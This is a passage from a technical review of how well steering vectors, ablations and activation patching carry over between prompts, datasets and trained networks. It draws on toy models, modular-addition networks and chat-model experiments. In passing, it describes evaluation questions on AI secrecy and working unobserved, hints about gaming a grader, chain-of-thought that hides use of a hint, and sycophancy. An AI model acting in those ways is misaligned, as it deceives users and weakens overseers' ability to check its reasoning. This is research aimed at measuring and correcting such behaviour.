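where $\bar{c}$ is the component's average over the source dataset. Only the steering effect does not depend on the input. Suppose the dataset has two prompts, and the component contributes 3 to the score on one and 1 on the other. Zero ablation changes the scores by −3 and −1, mean ablation by −1 and +1, and patching each prompt from the other by −2 and +2. A steering vector with $\alpha\, w \cdot v = 0.5$ adds 0.5 to both.

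Under these formulas, the average effect of zero ablation in a target setting is $-w$ times the component's average there, so anyone can compute it by recording the component on target prompts, without ablating anything. The effects of mean ablation average to zero over the dataset used to compute the mean, however much the component matters. On a new dataset the average effect can be nonzero, but it measures only the shift in the component's mean between the two datasets.

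In practice, the read-out weights $w$ usually vary from prompt to prompt, because experimenters usually score the right answer against a wrong one, and the right answer changes. This makes mean ablation useful again, but steering no longer has the same effect on every prompt. For example, a vector that raises the logit for "Paris" improves the score on prompts about the Louvre and lowers it on prompts where "Paris" is the wrong option.

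With a linear read-out, the strength $\alpha$ cancels and the transfer ratio is $w\cdot v_{\text{source}} / w\cdot v_{\text{target}}$. Strength would also cancel in Pinto's ratio of agent to chat effects if the read-out were linear. His ratios changed a great deal with strength, which is one sign that real read-outs are not linear.

### One vector with opposite effects

The main source of nonlinearity in a small network is the ReLU unit, which passes on a positive input and turns a negative one into zero. Two such units are enough to reverse an effect. Let the output be

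$$f(h) = \text{ReLU}(h) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(h-2).$$

This function is zero for negative $h$, rises to 2 at $h = 2$, and then falls at the same rate. Adding a vector that increases $h$ by 2 can therefore raise or lower the output, depending on the input. It moves an input at $h = -1$ to 1, which raises the output from 0 to 1, but it moves an input at $h = 3$ to 5, which lowers the output from 1 to −1. A similar effect could explain why steering vectors in language models push some inputs the wrong way.

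For any starting value, the effect of adding 2 is

$$
f(h+2) - f(h) =
\begin{cases}
0 & h \le -2 \\
h+2 & -2 \le h \le 0 \\
2-2h & 0 \le h \le 2 \\
-2 & h \ge 2
\end{cases}
$$

and it changes sign at $h=1$. Strength can also reverse the effect on a single input. Starting from $h=-1$, adding 3 raises the output by 2, but adding 6 lowers it by 1.

Ablating the same unit at $h=-1$ by setting $h$ to zero changes nothing, because $f(-1)$ and $f(0)$ are both 0. An experimenter could conclude that $h$ is irrelevant on this input, although steering it has a clear effect.

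Here $h$ is the effect modifier, and we can record it without intervening. If every source input had $h$ near −1, the source experiments would not show the reversal, but anyone who knew $f$ could still predict it for inputs with $h = 3$, even without source data there.

### An edit that later layers use as a state

Nobody can write down such a function for a whole language model. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, worked around this by training language models on a task whose rule is known. The model reads a list of moves and outputs the state they lead to. Each of the eight possible states combines one of four regions with one of two phases. The region depends only on how often each move occurs, whereas the phase also depends on the order of the moves.

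The task has two versions, based on the quaternion group $Q_8$ and the dihedral group $D_8$. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, and these are the only two groups with eight elements in which the order of operations matters. The versions have the same regions but differ in how moves update the phase. Making the move T twice returns to the starting state in $D_8$, but in $Q_8$ it returns to the starting region with the phase reversed.

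Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write down the state after every move before giving its final answer. They then edited the residual stream $z$ in layer 12, at the token that reports the current phase:

$$\tilde{z} = z + \Pi_U\big(\mu(\tilde{s}) - \mu(s)\big).$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the average residual stream in state $s$, and $\tilde{s}$ is the state with the same region and the opposite phase. $\Pi_U$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in a 16-dimensional subspace of the 3,584-dimensional stream. This subspace was estimated on separate data. The printed token stayed the same, so the text indicated one phase while the activations encoded the other.

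If later layers use the edited value as the current state, the model should apply the next move to $\tilde{s}$. It did so in 80% of cases in $Q_8$ and 91% in $D_8$. Edits of the same rank in a random subspace, or in the directions outside the chosen subspace, produced that answer about 2% of the time.

Shih and colleagues ran two controls to check whether the edit might still have supplied an answer instead of a state. In the move-swap control, they kept the edited state and changed the next move. The model's answers matched the given move more often than the alternative, by 0.57 in $Q_8$ and 0.68 in $D_8$. A vector that only favoured one phase would give a difference of about zero. In the conflicting-continuation control, they copied the activation from a real occurrence of $\tilde{s}$ that had led to a different next phase. The model's answer matched the current move in 80% of cases in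 $Q_8$ and 90% in $D_8$, and in the rest it matched the phase that had followed the copied occurrence.

These controls do not rule out an edit that reverses whatever phase the model is about to write, because in both groups reversing the phase of a state always reverses the phase of the next state. But the added vector does not depend on the next move, so it cannot reverse the written phase by adding a fixed amount to one answer's logit. Later layers must combine the vector with the move. Editing the region would be a stricter test, because the region's effect on the next phase differs from move to move.

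The result depended on the training. Shih and colleagues also tested the unmodified base model and a model fine-tuned on the same moves and final answers without the intermediate states. A probe read the current phase perfectly in all three models, since the phase is the printed token, but the edit left the two comparison models at chance. In $Q_8$ this is weak evidence about the edit, because a probe for the next phase never exceeded 54% in those models, so there may have been no computation to redirect. The $D_8$ result is stronger evidence, because the next-phase probe reached about 75% and the edit still failed.

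The procedure also worked in a second model family. They repeated it in Mistral-7B, a model from another developer, and rebuilt the edit from that model's own activations. Next-state agreement was 0.93 in $Q_8$ and 0.94 in $D_8$, and both controls gave gaps between 0.84 and 0.89.

All these tests gave the model a correct trace up to the edited token. Shih and colleagues also had Qwen write its own trace, and kept only the runs that were correct up to that token (46% in $Q_8$ and 77% in $D_8$). In those runs, agreement was 0.66 in $Q_8$, below their preset threshold of 0.70, and 0.90 in $D_8$. The final answer followed the edited state in 72% of the $Q_8$ runs and 85% of the $D_8$ runs. This is partly expected, because once the model has printed a changed state, it can read the change from its own text.

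An ablation carried over much less well than the edit. In the $Q_8$ model, Shih and colleagues blocked one attention connection in layer 22, from the current-phase token to the position that predicts the next phase. This removed 94% of the edit's selectivity, meaning the model's preference for the edited continuation over the original one. In the $D_8$ model, blocking the same connection removed only 24%, and blocking a set of four connections removed 69%. Both models have a phase that can be edited, but later layers use it by different routes, even though the models started from the same weights and had the same kind of training.

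### Why a state edit should carry over when a push need not

The model computes an answer $g(s, m)$ from state $s$ and next move $m$. If an edit replaces $s$ with $\tilde{s}$, the answer becomes $g(\tilde{s}, m)$ for every move. An experimenter who has checked a few moves can then calculate the answers for the rest from $g$. In a selection diagram, a new mix of moves adds an $S$ node pointing to $m$ and leaves $g$ unchanged.

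A push towards one answer does not have this consequence. In the invented example below, the score is the logit of phase 1 minus the logit of phase 0, so the model answers 1 when the score is positive. The push adds 5 to the score.

| | Next move A | Next move B |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | −3 | +3 |
| State edit | +3 | −3 |
| Push of +5 | +2 | +8 |

On move A, the state edit and the push both change the answer from 0 to 1. On move B, the state edit gives 0 but the push gives 1, so a researcher who mistook the push for a state edit would wrongly predict 0.

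The argument for carry-over holds only if the model has learned the new operation and that operation reads the state from the place the experimenter edited. The second condition may fail if the model keeps another copy of the state elsewhere, for instance at the printed token. The tests by Shih and colleagues used new sequences of the four moves from training, so they support carry-over to new combinations of known operations. It is still unknown whether the edit would affect a different task that uses the same state.

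A constant push towards refusal could be enough for a developer who wants a model to refuse every request in some category, because the desired output is the same whatever the details. But large pushes can carry activations past the range where the response was measured. This happened in the ReLU example, where adding 6 instead of 3 reversed the effect.

### Function vectors compared with natural activations

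Researchers do use pushes of that size. Shih and colleagues examined function vectors, which are steering vectors built from the outputs of selected attention heads, averaged over prompts that demonstrate a task. The tasks were turning present-tense verbs into the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English words into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt contained ten worked examples and a question. They shuffled the answers among the examples, which hides the task, and then tried to restore the right answer to the question by intervening at the last token.

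As a reference, Shih and colleagues replaced the last token's residual stream with its value from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later layer. The model then preferred the right answer to the alternative on all 64 test prompts. The table gives their other effects as fractions of this reference effect.

| Intervention at the last token | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation, all remaining layers (reference) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
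| Natural activation, one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector scaled to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Another task's function vector, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The function vector at its usual strength was 77 times as long as the median natural change between the two prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When the experimenters scaled it down to the natural size, it had almost no effect. Inserting the model's own activation at a single layer also had almost no effect. So the vectors did not work by recreating the activation the model normally reaches at that point.

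The models may still have an internal task state. The one-layer patch left all the earlier tokens as they were in the shuffled prompt, so later layers could read the misleading examples again. The state may be spread over several positions or form in a later layer.

In Llama, only the right task's vector helped much, but in Qwen a vector from a different task did slightly better than the right one. The past-tense vector's success in Qwen is therefore only weak evidence of how that model represents the past tense.

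Shih and colleagues also kept the task the same but swapped which of two arbitrary labels stood for the correct answer. Without steering, Qwen followed the new assignment on 93% of pairs and Llama on 70%. The steering effect did not reverse with the assignment, and part of it stayed attached to the same literal label. Given the invented example, we would expect this kind of failure from a push. In a further test, they added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. The task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, so they found no sign that the models had quickly converted the push into a lasting state of their own.

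The two kinds of intervention can have similar effects on a model's output while changing its activations differently. In the $Q_8$ model, a steering vector built from attention heads produced the intended next state on 64% of held-out examples, fairly close to the 80% for the state edit. But it changed the activations by about twice as much as the state edit did, and at most 13% of the change's squared length lay in the subspace that the state edit used.

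The lexical results come from only two combinations of model, task and layer, which the experimenters picked because steering worked well there. The results therefore don't show how often successful steering is lexical. The differences between Qwen and Llama may also come from the tasks.

### Networks that add in different ways

So far, experimenters have either kept an intervention within one trained model or rebuilt it for the next. With small networks, they can train many models on the same problem and compare the mechanisms directly. A popular problem is modular addition, in which the network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ and must give the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $p$. On a clock, for example, $p$ is 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock.

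Networks often solve this by placing the numbers on a circle, with $a$ at the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ and $k$ is a whole number. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, describe two ways to continue from there. In the Clock algorithm, the network multiplies coordinates to add the two angles, and the logit for a candidate answer $c$ is

$$\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

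which is largest when $c$ is the right answer. In the Pizza algorithm, the network takes the midpoint of the two points, which equals

$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

The direction of the midpoint depends on the sum, but its length depends on the difference. The resulting logit carries the length along:

$$\Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

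When the two numbers lie opposite each other, the factor in front is zero. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish the sums 8 and 10. A Pizza network can get around this by using several circles with different $k$, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

Zhong and colleagues trained one transformer with constant attention, which they identified as Pizza, and one with ordinary attention, which they identified as Clock. Both solved the task with $p = 59$. Keeping only three circles in the number embeddings left the Clock network at 100% accuracy but reduced the Pizza network to 91.4%. With a single circle, the Pizza network fell to 32.8%, and its accuracy dropped to zero at certain values of $a-b$. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on $a-b$. The difference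 between the inputs is therefore an effect modifier only in the Pizza network, and the networks' behaviour on the original task would not have shown this.

Which algorithm a network learned depended on design choices. As Zhong and colleagues moved attention from constant to fully learned, networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock algorithm, and wider networks switched at a setting closer to fully learned attention. Many networks learned neither algorithm. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers with perfect validation accuracy had circular embeddings by a strict criterion, as did around a tenth or fewer of the deeper ones.

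Researchers now dispute whether Clock and Pizza are two algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, grouped each network's first-layer neurons by the circle they respond to and studied each group as a whole. In one Clock and one Pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues, the inputs to a group formed the same flat disc, the shape that the midpoint calculation predicts. Across 703 trained networks, the two kinds of attention gave almost the same distribution of neuron properties. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock representation is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, likewise find one abstract algorithm in both kinds of network, despite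 what they call low-level differences.

This is good evidence about the first-layer geometry, but it doesn't overturn the ablation results, which come from intervening on the networks and hold whatever the algorithm is called. Whether an intervention transfers depends on the low-level differences, because two networks can share an algorithm at an abstract level and still respond differently when someone deletes the same part.

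Networks that use the same algorithm can still use different circles. For $p=59$ there are 29 distinct circles, because $k$ and $59-k$ give the same one, and any of them can support the calculation. Removing the circle with $k=17$ damages a network that relies on it but doesn't affect one that never formed it.

### Group operations and the choice of representation

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) found the same arbitrariness in a wider family of tasks, in which a network must combine two elements of a group. Their main example is the group of 120 rearrangements of five objects. They propose that the network uses a representation, which assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each rearrangement $a$ so that multiplying matrices corresponds to performing one rearrangement after another. The network computes $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$ and scores each candidate $c$ by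 the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, which is largest when $c = ab$.

Their main network used two representations, "standard", which consists of 4×4 matrices, and "sign", a single number that records whether a rearrangement takes an even or an odd number of swaps. Removing the standard component of $\rho(ab)$ from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Removing the sign component raised it only to 0.0009.

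Chughtai and colleagues then trained the same architecture 50 times from different random starting points. Most networks learned the sign and standard representations, but some learned others, and the number of representations also varied. They call this weak universality, meaning that all the networks draw on the same family of solutions, but examining one network doesn't reveal which members of the family another will use. Ablating the standard representation could therefore destroy one network's performance but would remove nothing from a network that had not learned it.

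Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) later questioned the mechanism itself in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. Using the same experimental setup, they found no evidence that the networks store these matrices, except for the sign representation. They argue that the networks count shared cosets. A coset is a block of related elements, such as all the rearrangements that send the first object to third place. The right answer shares the most cosets with $ab$. They also prove that, for the kinds of coset they observed, this count is correlated with the trace. Ablating the standard component would therefore do damage under either explanation, so its effect cannot show which one is correct.

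In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) judge that both accounts describe individual neurons correctly but don't explain precisely how the neurons combine. Their own explanation did not hold for some of the 100 networks they trained on the same group. So even for networks of this size, calling a mechanism "known" may mean that there is a good explanation for most of the networks, but not all.

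### How far small networks can speak for large ones

Language models trained on one narrow task can also learn different methods that produce the same behaviour. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to track three or five objects through a sequence of up to 100 rearrangements. Some models combined neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, the pairs into fours, and so on through the layers. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even (the parity), then found the rest of the answer in a similar layered way. Training runs that differed only in the order of the data could produce either method.

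Patching gave different results in the two groups. Li and colleagues changed the first rearrangement in a sequence and then restored the original activations for the early part of the sequence at a given layer. In the models that used parity, the middle layers had already passed the parity to the final token. Restoring the earlier tokens' activations there could recover the rest of the answer but left the changed parity in place, so the models produced states with the wrong parity. The effect of patching in these models therefore depends on whether the original and changed sequences have the same parity. The other models have no parity step. They also tended to stay accurate on longer sequences, so the internal difference eventually showed in behaviour.

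These studies show that an intervention can have different effects in two networks trained on the same task and data to the same accuracy, in some cases even when the networks also share an architecture.

Results from small networks don't show how often carry-over fails in large ones. The small networks' tasks have unusual symmetry, with dozens of interchangeable circles and nothing in the data to favour one. This probably makes arbitrary choices more common than they would be for a typical feature of language. However, carry-over could also fail more often in larger networks, because they have room for several mechanisms at once. Chughtai and colleagues did not test whether their findings extend to larger models on practical tasks. Li and colleagues used real language-model architectures, and in some runs pretrained weights, but did not establish whether these mechanisms operate when a model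 follows a situation described in ordinary language.

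## Steering the same behaviour with new prompts and datasets

The mechanisms of chat models are mostly unknown, so experimenters have to measure whether a steering vector still works under a new prompt. Tan and colleagues, who set the pattern for these measurements, tested 40 behaviours. Most came from a collection for which a language model wrote 1,000 questions on each of many traits, from political views to willingness to accept a new goal. A typical question asks whether the model would say "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved", with "No" as answer A and "Yes" as answer B.

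### Forty behaviours under one prompt

As before, steerability is the slope of the mean logit difference, $\bar m(\alpha)$, over seven strengths $\alpha$ from −1.5 to 1.5. Because these are symmetric about zero, the slope is

$$\text{steerability} = \frac{\sum_\alpha \alpha\,\bar m(\alpha)}{\sum_\alpha \alpha^2} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_\alpha \alpha\,\bar m(\alpha).$$

A steerability of 2 means that each unit of steering strength raises the logit difference by about 2. The largest strengths in either direction affect this value most. Steerability can also be calculated for a single question, where a negative value means that the vector shifts the model's answer to that question in the wrong direction.

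Every behaviour included some questions with negative slopes. For behaviours that were easy to steer, such as accepting a new goal that is neither more nor less dangerous, the slopes formed one cluster around the median. Behaviours with low medians more often had two clusters, one of which was sometimes negative. When the slopes form two clusters, their average describes neither. The preference for small immediate rewards over larger delayed ones had two clusters of this kind.

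The bias towards particular answer letters described earlier is part of the explanation. In datasets with yes-or-no answers, models were also generally easier to steer towards the behaviour when "Yes" was the answer that showed it. Suppose a vector has a slope of +1.4 on questions where B is the desired answer and −0.6 where A is. With equal numbers of each, the average is +0.4, which looks like modest success even though the vector has the opposite of the intended effect on half of the questions.

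Calibrating the model's answers doesn't remove this bias. Calibration adds the same amount to one letter's logit with or without steering, so subtracting the unsteered result cancels that amount.

The letter and the yes-or-no wording explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others. This limits the use of the reweighting formula, which requires knowing which properties of a question modify the effect. Tan and colleagues also checked whether they had steered the worst datasets at the wrong layer, and found that the best layer was the same for almost all of them.

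### The same questions under conflicting instructions

To change the setting, Tan and colleagues added an instruction for or against the behaviour. For the questions on secrecy, the instructions were "You believe you are not being watched by humans" and the same sentence without "not". They put the instruction either in the system message or before the question in the user's message, and ran four transfer tests:

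| Prompt used to build the vector | Prompt used to test it |
|---|---|
| Plain | User's message encourages the behaviour |
| Plain | User's message discourages it |
| System message encourages the behaviour | User's message discourages it |
| System message discourages the behaviour | User's message encourages it |

Vectors built under different prompts can differ in length, and a longer vector would appear more effective at the same nominal strength. The researchers therefore rescaled every vector to the length of the plain-prompt vector.

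Behaviours that were easy to steer under the plain prompt were mostly easy to steer under the changed prompts too. The rank correlation between steerability under the two kinds of prompt was 0.89 in Llama-2-7b and 0.69 in Qwen-1.5-14b. Average steerability was lower under the changed prompts, especially in Qwen.

A rank correlation can be high even when steering loses much of its effect. If every vector lost half of its effect under the new prompt, the behaviours would stay in the same order and the correlation would be 1. The correlation also rises when the set of behaviours includes some that no prompt makes steerable. It is therefore much better evidence of which behaviours will steer well than of how strongly they will steer.

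The transfer ratio tended to be higher when the unsteered model answered similarly under the two prompts. A large gap between the unsteered answers could therefore be a useful warning sign of poor transfer, and it can be measured without steering the model. But the correlation between this gap and the transfer ratio was weak, at −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen. The direction of the relation is also inconvenient for developers, who usually want to steer a model towards behaviour it does not already show.

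Largely the same behaviours were steerable in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 under the plain prompt and 0.59 under the changed ones. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. They also suggest that some datasets were too small or too poor to yield a good vector, so the similarity between the models may partly reflect bad questions that made steering fail in both.

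All of these tests changed the instruction but kept the same style of question, so anything specific to the two-answer format was present on both sides of the comparison.

### Geometric predictors of reliability

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for properties of the activations that distinguish reliable vectors from unreliable ones. The experiments used Llama-2-7b and 36 datasets from the same collection. Braun built each vector from 250 question pairs and tested it on 500 questions.

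The first predictor is directional agreement. Write $d_i$ for the difference between the two activations on question $i$, so that the steering vector $v$ is the average of the $d_i$. Directional agreement is the average cosine of the angle between them and $v$:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{d_i \cdot v}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

For example, a dataset with the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) would give the same steering vector as one with (1, 3) and (1, −3), because both pairs average to (1, 0). The agreement is 0.98 in the first dataset and 0.32 in the second, where the vector resembles neither difference.

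Agreement predicted both the size of the steering effect and the share of questions on which steering shifted the answer the wrong way. The individual differences pointed in nearly the same direction as the vector in the six datasets that were easiest to steer, but they were scattered in the six hardest, and some were at right angles to it.

Collecting more questions would not fix this. Suppose all the differences have length 1 and their average cosine with the true mean direction is $c$. The vector computed from $n$ of them then has a cosine with the true direction of roughly

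$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{c^2 + (1-c^2)/n}}.$$

With $c = 0.3$ and 250 questions, the estimated average has a cosine of 0.98 with the true average, although a typical difference lies about 73° from the true average. Braun's measurements are consistent with this. For most datasets, including many whose vectors steered badly, about 150 pairs were enough to produce a vector with a cosine above 0.95 to the one from 500 pairs.

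The second predictor is separability. Braun projected the activations onto the line through the two group averages, and divided the distance between the averages by the typical spread within a group:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}.$$

If the averages are at +1 and −1 and each group has a standard deviation of 1, then $d' = 2$ and the groups overlap only moderately. With a standard deviation of 4, $d' = 0.5$ and an activation's position on the line is a poor guide to which answer it came with, so pushing it along the line may barely change the answer. Steering tended to be more reliable when separability was higher. Braun found the same with two other lines, chosen by standard classification methods to separate the groups.

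Braun attributes both findings to the use of a single straight direction for a behaviour that the model represents in a more complicated way. This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation across datasets in one model. The test questions always had the same format, so the results show which behaviours can be steered reliably in the setting where the vector was built. An experimenter with labelled pairs from a new setting could compute both measures there before steering, but these experiments do not test whether the measures would predict a loss of effect when the vector is moved to that setting.

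Braun also varied whether the prompts used to build the vectors included an instruction, five worked examples and an answer at the end. Seven of the eight combinations are usable, because without any of the three the positive and negative prompts would be identical. The seven vectors for a behaviour pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets.

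### An effect that fails to transfer and one that was never there

A steering vector may have no effect in a new setting because it is the wrong vector, or because no vector of its kind works there. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* calls the first a problem of transfer and the second a problem of efficacy. The paper studies whether a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, discloses that the model used a hint.

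The researchers gave three models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. Each hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, a block of metadata, a way to game the grader or an unethical insider tip. The questions came from the datasets GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU (academic knowledge in many fields) and BBH (a mixture of reasoning tasks). The researchers built each steering vector by taking the average activations over reasoning that mentioned the hint and subtracting the average over reasoning that did not.

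The score is the share of answers that gain a mention of the hint under steering minus the share that lose one, so it can be small even when both shares are large. With the professor's opinion as the hint on GPQA, steering Gemma-3 12B added a mention to 22% of answers and removed one from 16%, for a score of +0.06.

The effects on GPQA were mostly small, even when the experimenters built the vector for the same hint:

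| Hint on GPQA | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3.5 9B | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | +0.02 | +0.05 | +0.06 |
| Metadata | −0.07 | −0.02 | +0.04 |
| Gaming the grader | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| Unethical tip | −0.01 | −0.04 | +0.18 |

Each cell is based on roughly 130 to 140 questions, so the 90% intervals range from ±0.05 to ±0.09. Among the positive effects, only the +0.18 is clearly above zero. On the other two datasets, the professor's opinion had larger effects in Gemma-3 12B (+0.10 on BBH and +0.26 on MMLU) but almost no effect in the smaller models.

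The experimenters then applied each hint's vector to the other hints, and each dataset's vector to the other datasets. Across the three models, this gave 36 transferred effects for hints and 18 for datasets. In both tables, the effects within a column, which share a target, were similar wherever the vectors came from. Transferred effects correlated with the effect of the target's own vector (0.87 across hints and 0.97 across datasets), but hardly with the vector's effect on the hint or dataset it came from (0.11 and 0.22).

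The high correlations are partly an artefact. The experimenters tested the carried vector and the target's own vector on the same questions and compared both with the same unsteered answers, so chance variation in those answers moves both effects together. When they measured the two effects on separate halves of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.41 for hints and 0.75 for datasets. After they corrected for the smaller samples, both correlations were consistent with 1, though the estimate for hints was imprecise. The results for datasets are therefore better evidence than those for hints, which depend heavily on the one hint with a clear effect.

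Gemma-3 4B showed almost no steering effect that could transfer, so its results don't show whether steering transfers. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors built on BBH and MMLU did nothing useful on those datasets, but all of them increased mentions on GPQA. A vector that fails in its source setting may therefore still work elsewhere, and an experimenter who discards it after the first test would miss this.

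Vectors pointing in different directions could have similar effects. In Gemma-3 12B, the BBH vector was almost at right angles to the MMLU vector (a cosine of 0.04) but still worked on MMLU. The experimenters also used numerical optimisation to search for vectors that made chosen replies more likely. These were nearly at right angles to the averaged vectors but had similar effects on each dataset.

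Perhaps many disturbances of the right size make Gemma-3 12B more likely to mention a hint on MMLU. The column would then look uniform even if the vectors had nothing in common. Comparing learned vectors with one another can't rule this out, but testing random vectors of the same length could. Differences between datasets may also partly be differences between layers, because the experimenters chose the layer separately for each combination of dataset and hint (layer 3 for BBH, 10 for MMLU and 15 for GPQA in Gemma-3 12B).

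The same score can also mean different things on different datasets. On MMLU, steering reduced the share of hint-following answers that failed to mention the hint from 0.31 to 0.05, as intended. On GPQA, steering raised the overall rate of mentioning the hint from 0.55 to 0.62, but the share of hint-following answers that didn't mention it fell only from 0.39 to 0.37. Most of the new mentions were in answers that hadn't followed the hint, so they did little to make the reasoning more faithful.

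### Freezing the vector before the test

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) ran the random-vector comparison for ordinary behaviours. The experiments covered four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including sycophancy (agreeing with the user), refusal and hallucination. Each question offered two answers, and Raj scored each model by the average probability it gave the answer showing the behaviour, counting only those two. Learned vectors moved this score by 0.124 on average in the intended direction. Random vectors of the same length moved it by 0.004 or less in every model. For these behaviours, at least, the effect depends on the vector's direction, not only its length.

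Raj also guarded against tuning on the test data. Raj chose the layer using behavioural validation questions, then chose the strength with the largest effect that kept the loss of accuracy on three general benchmarks within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Both settings stayed fixed after that.

Across 109 frozen interventions, the rank correlation between validation and test effects was 0.945, and the mean effect barely changed, from 0.125 to 0.124. But the test questions came from the same datasets, so this is evidence about new samples, not new settings. The 109 cases also cover different behaviours and strengths, so it isn't surprising that the interventions that were strong in one sample were also strong in the next.

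On new questions, the interventions kept their behavioural effect more often than they stayed within the limit on side effects. Under the 1-point limit, 23 of 24 interventions still changed the behaviour in the intended direction, but only 9 also stayed within the limit on new benchmark questions. Under the 3-point limit, 40 of 55 passed both tests. Raj notes that the failures at 1 point may reflect conservative confidence intervals more than real damage. Even so, a vector can keep its main effect in a new sample but lose the accuracy that justified its strength.

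To test a real change of setting, Raj used sycophancy because the data cover two subjects, opinions about natural language processing (NLP) research and political opinions. Raj built vectors from each subject and tested them on the other, steering both towards and away from sycophancy in four models, for a total of 16 cases. The effect had the intended sign in 14 cases, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in nine of these. Those nine include all four cases from Llama 3.1, three from Qwen2.5, and one each from Llama 2 and Mistral.

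The only clear reversal was in Mistral, where a vector derived from NLP questions and meant to reduce sycophancy increased it by 0.026 on political questions. This is weak evidence of a real reversal, because 16 tests would produce an average of 0.4 such cases by chance even if no vector had any effect. The nine clear successes are far more than chance would produce.

Raj summarises the size of the effects by dividing each carried effect by the same vector's effect at home. Over the nine cases with a clear effect at home, the median was 46.5%. Raj's figures also allow us to calculate the transfer ratio, which instead divides by the effect of the target's own vector. The two measures can disagree completely, as these results for steering away from sycophancy show:

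| Model and target subject | Carried vector | Target's own vector | Transfer ratio | Share of home effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, politics | 0.070 | 0.032 | 2.2 | 27% |
| Llama 3.1, NLP | 0.085 | 0.264 | 0.32 | 266% |
| Qwen2.5, politics | 0.085 | 0.058 | 1.5 | 236% |
| Qwen2.5, NLP | 0.010 | 0.036 | 0.28 | 17% |
| Llama 2, politics | 0.008 | 0.038 | 0.21 | 6% |
| Llama 2, NLP | 0.036 | 0.132 | 0.27 | 95% |

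(Mistral is missing because its own political vector had no reliable effect, which makes the ratio meaningless.)

In Llama 3.1, on both NLP and political questions, the vector built from NLP questions has a larger effect than the vector built from political questions. Both vectors have more effect on NLP questions than on political ones. The NLP vector seems to lose most of its effect on political questions, and the political vector achieves only a third of the NLP vector's effect on NLP questions. The origin of the vector therefore mattered here, unlike in the experiments on hints. These ratios are rough because some of the effects are small and their intervals are wide.

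This test was also fairly gentle, because the layer and strength came from Raj's main sycophancy experiment, which had pooled both subjects. Only the vector's direction was set without data from the target subject. In a stricter test, Raj applied the hallucination vectors unchanged to 150 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions, which Raj had not used to build or tune them. Steering shifted the results in the intended direction in seven of eight cases, by 0.035 to 0.092, and all seven intervals excluded zero. In the eighth, steering Qwen2.5 away from hallucination had a small effect in the wrong direction, with an interval that included zero.

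Raj also checked whether the angle between two vectors predicts how steering with one affects the other's behaviour. Raj steered one of the seven behaviours at a time and measured the other six, at seven depths in each model. The correlation between the cosine of the angle and the effect was 0.29, but it fell to 0.04 when Raj ignored the signs and compared only sizes. The angle therefore weakly predicts whether steering one behaviour increases or decreases another, but not by how much.

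### From answer letters to written text

Nearly all of these scores compare the logits of two answer tokens. Tan and colleagues defend this choice by noting that A and B consistently had the two highest logits on their prompts. They also cite earlier work which found that when a reply begins with one of these letters, the rest usually agrees with it. They accept, however, that freely written text is the setting that really matters.

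A score that compares only two answers can miss damage from steering because it leaves out every other token. Suppose the logits are 10 for answer A, 9 for answer B and 5 for an unrelated token. Counting only the two answers, the probability of B is 27%. If steering changes the logits to 4, 5 and 8, that figure rises to 73%, which looks like a strong effect in favour of B. But when all three tokens are counted, B's probability has fallen from 27% to 5% and the unrelated token's is now about 94%, so the model would probably give neither answer.

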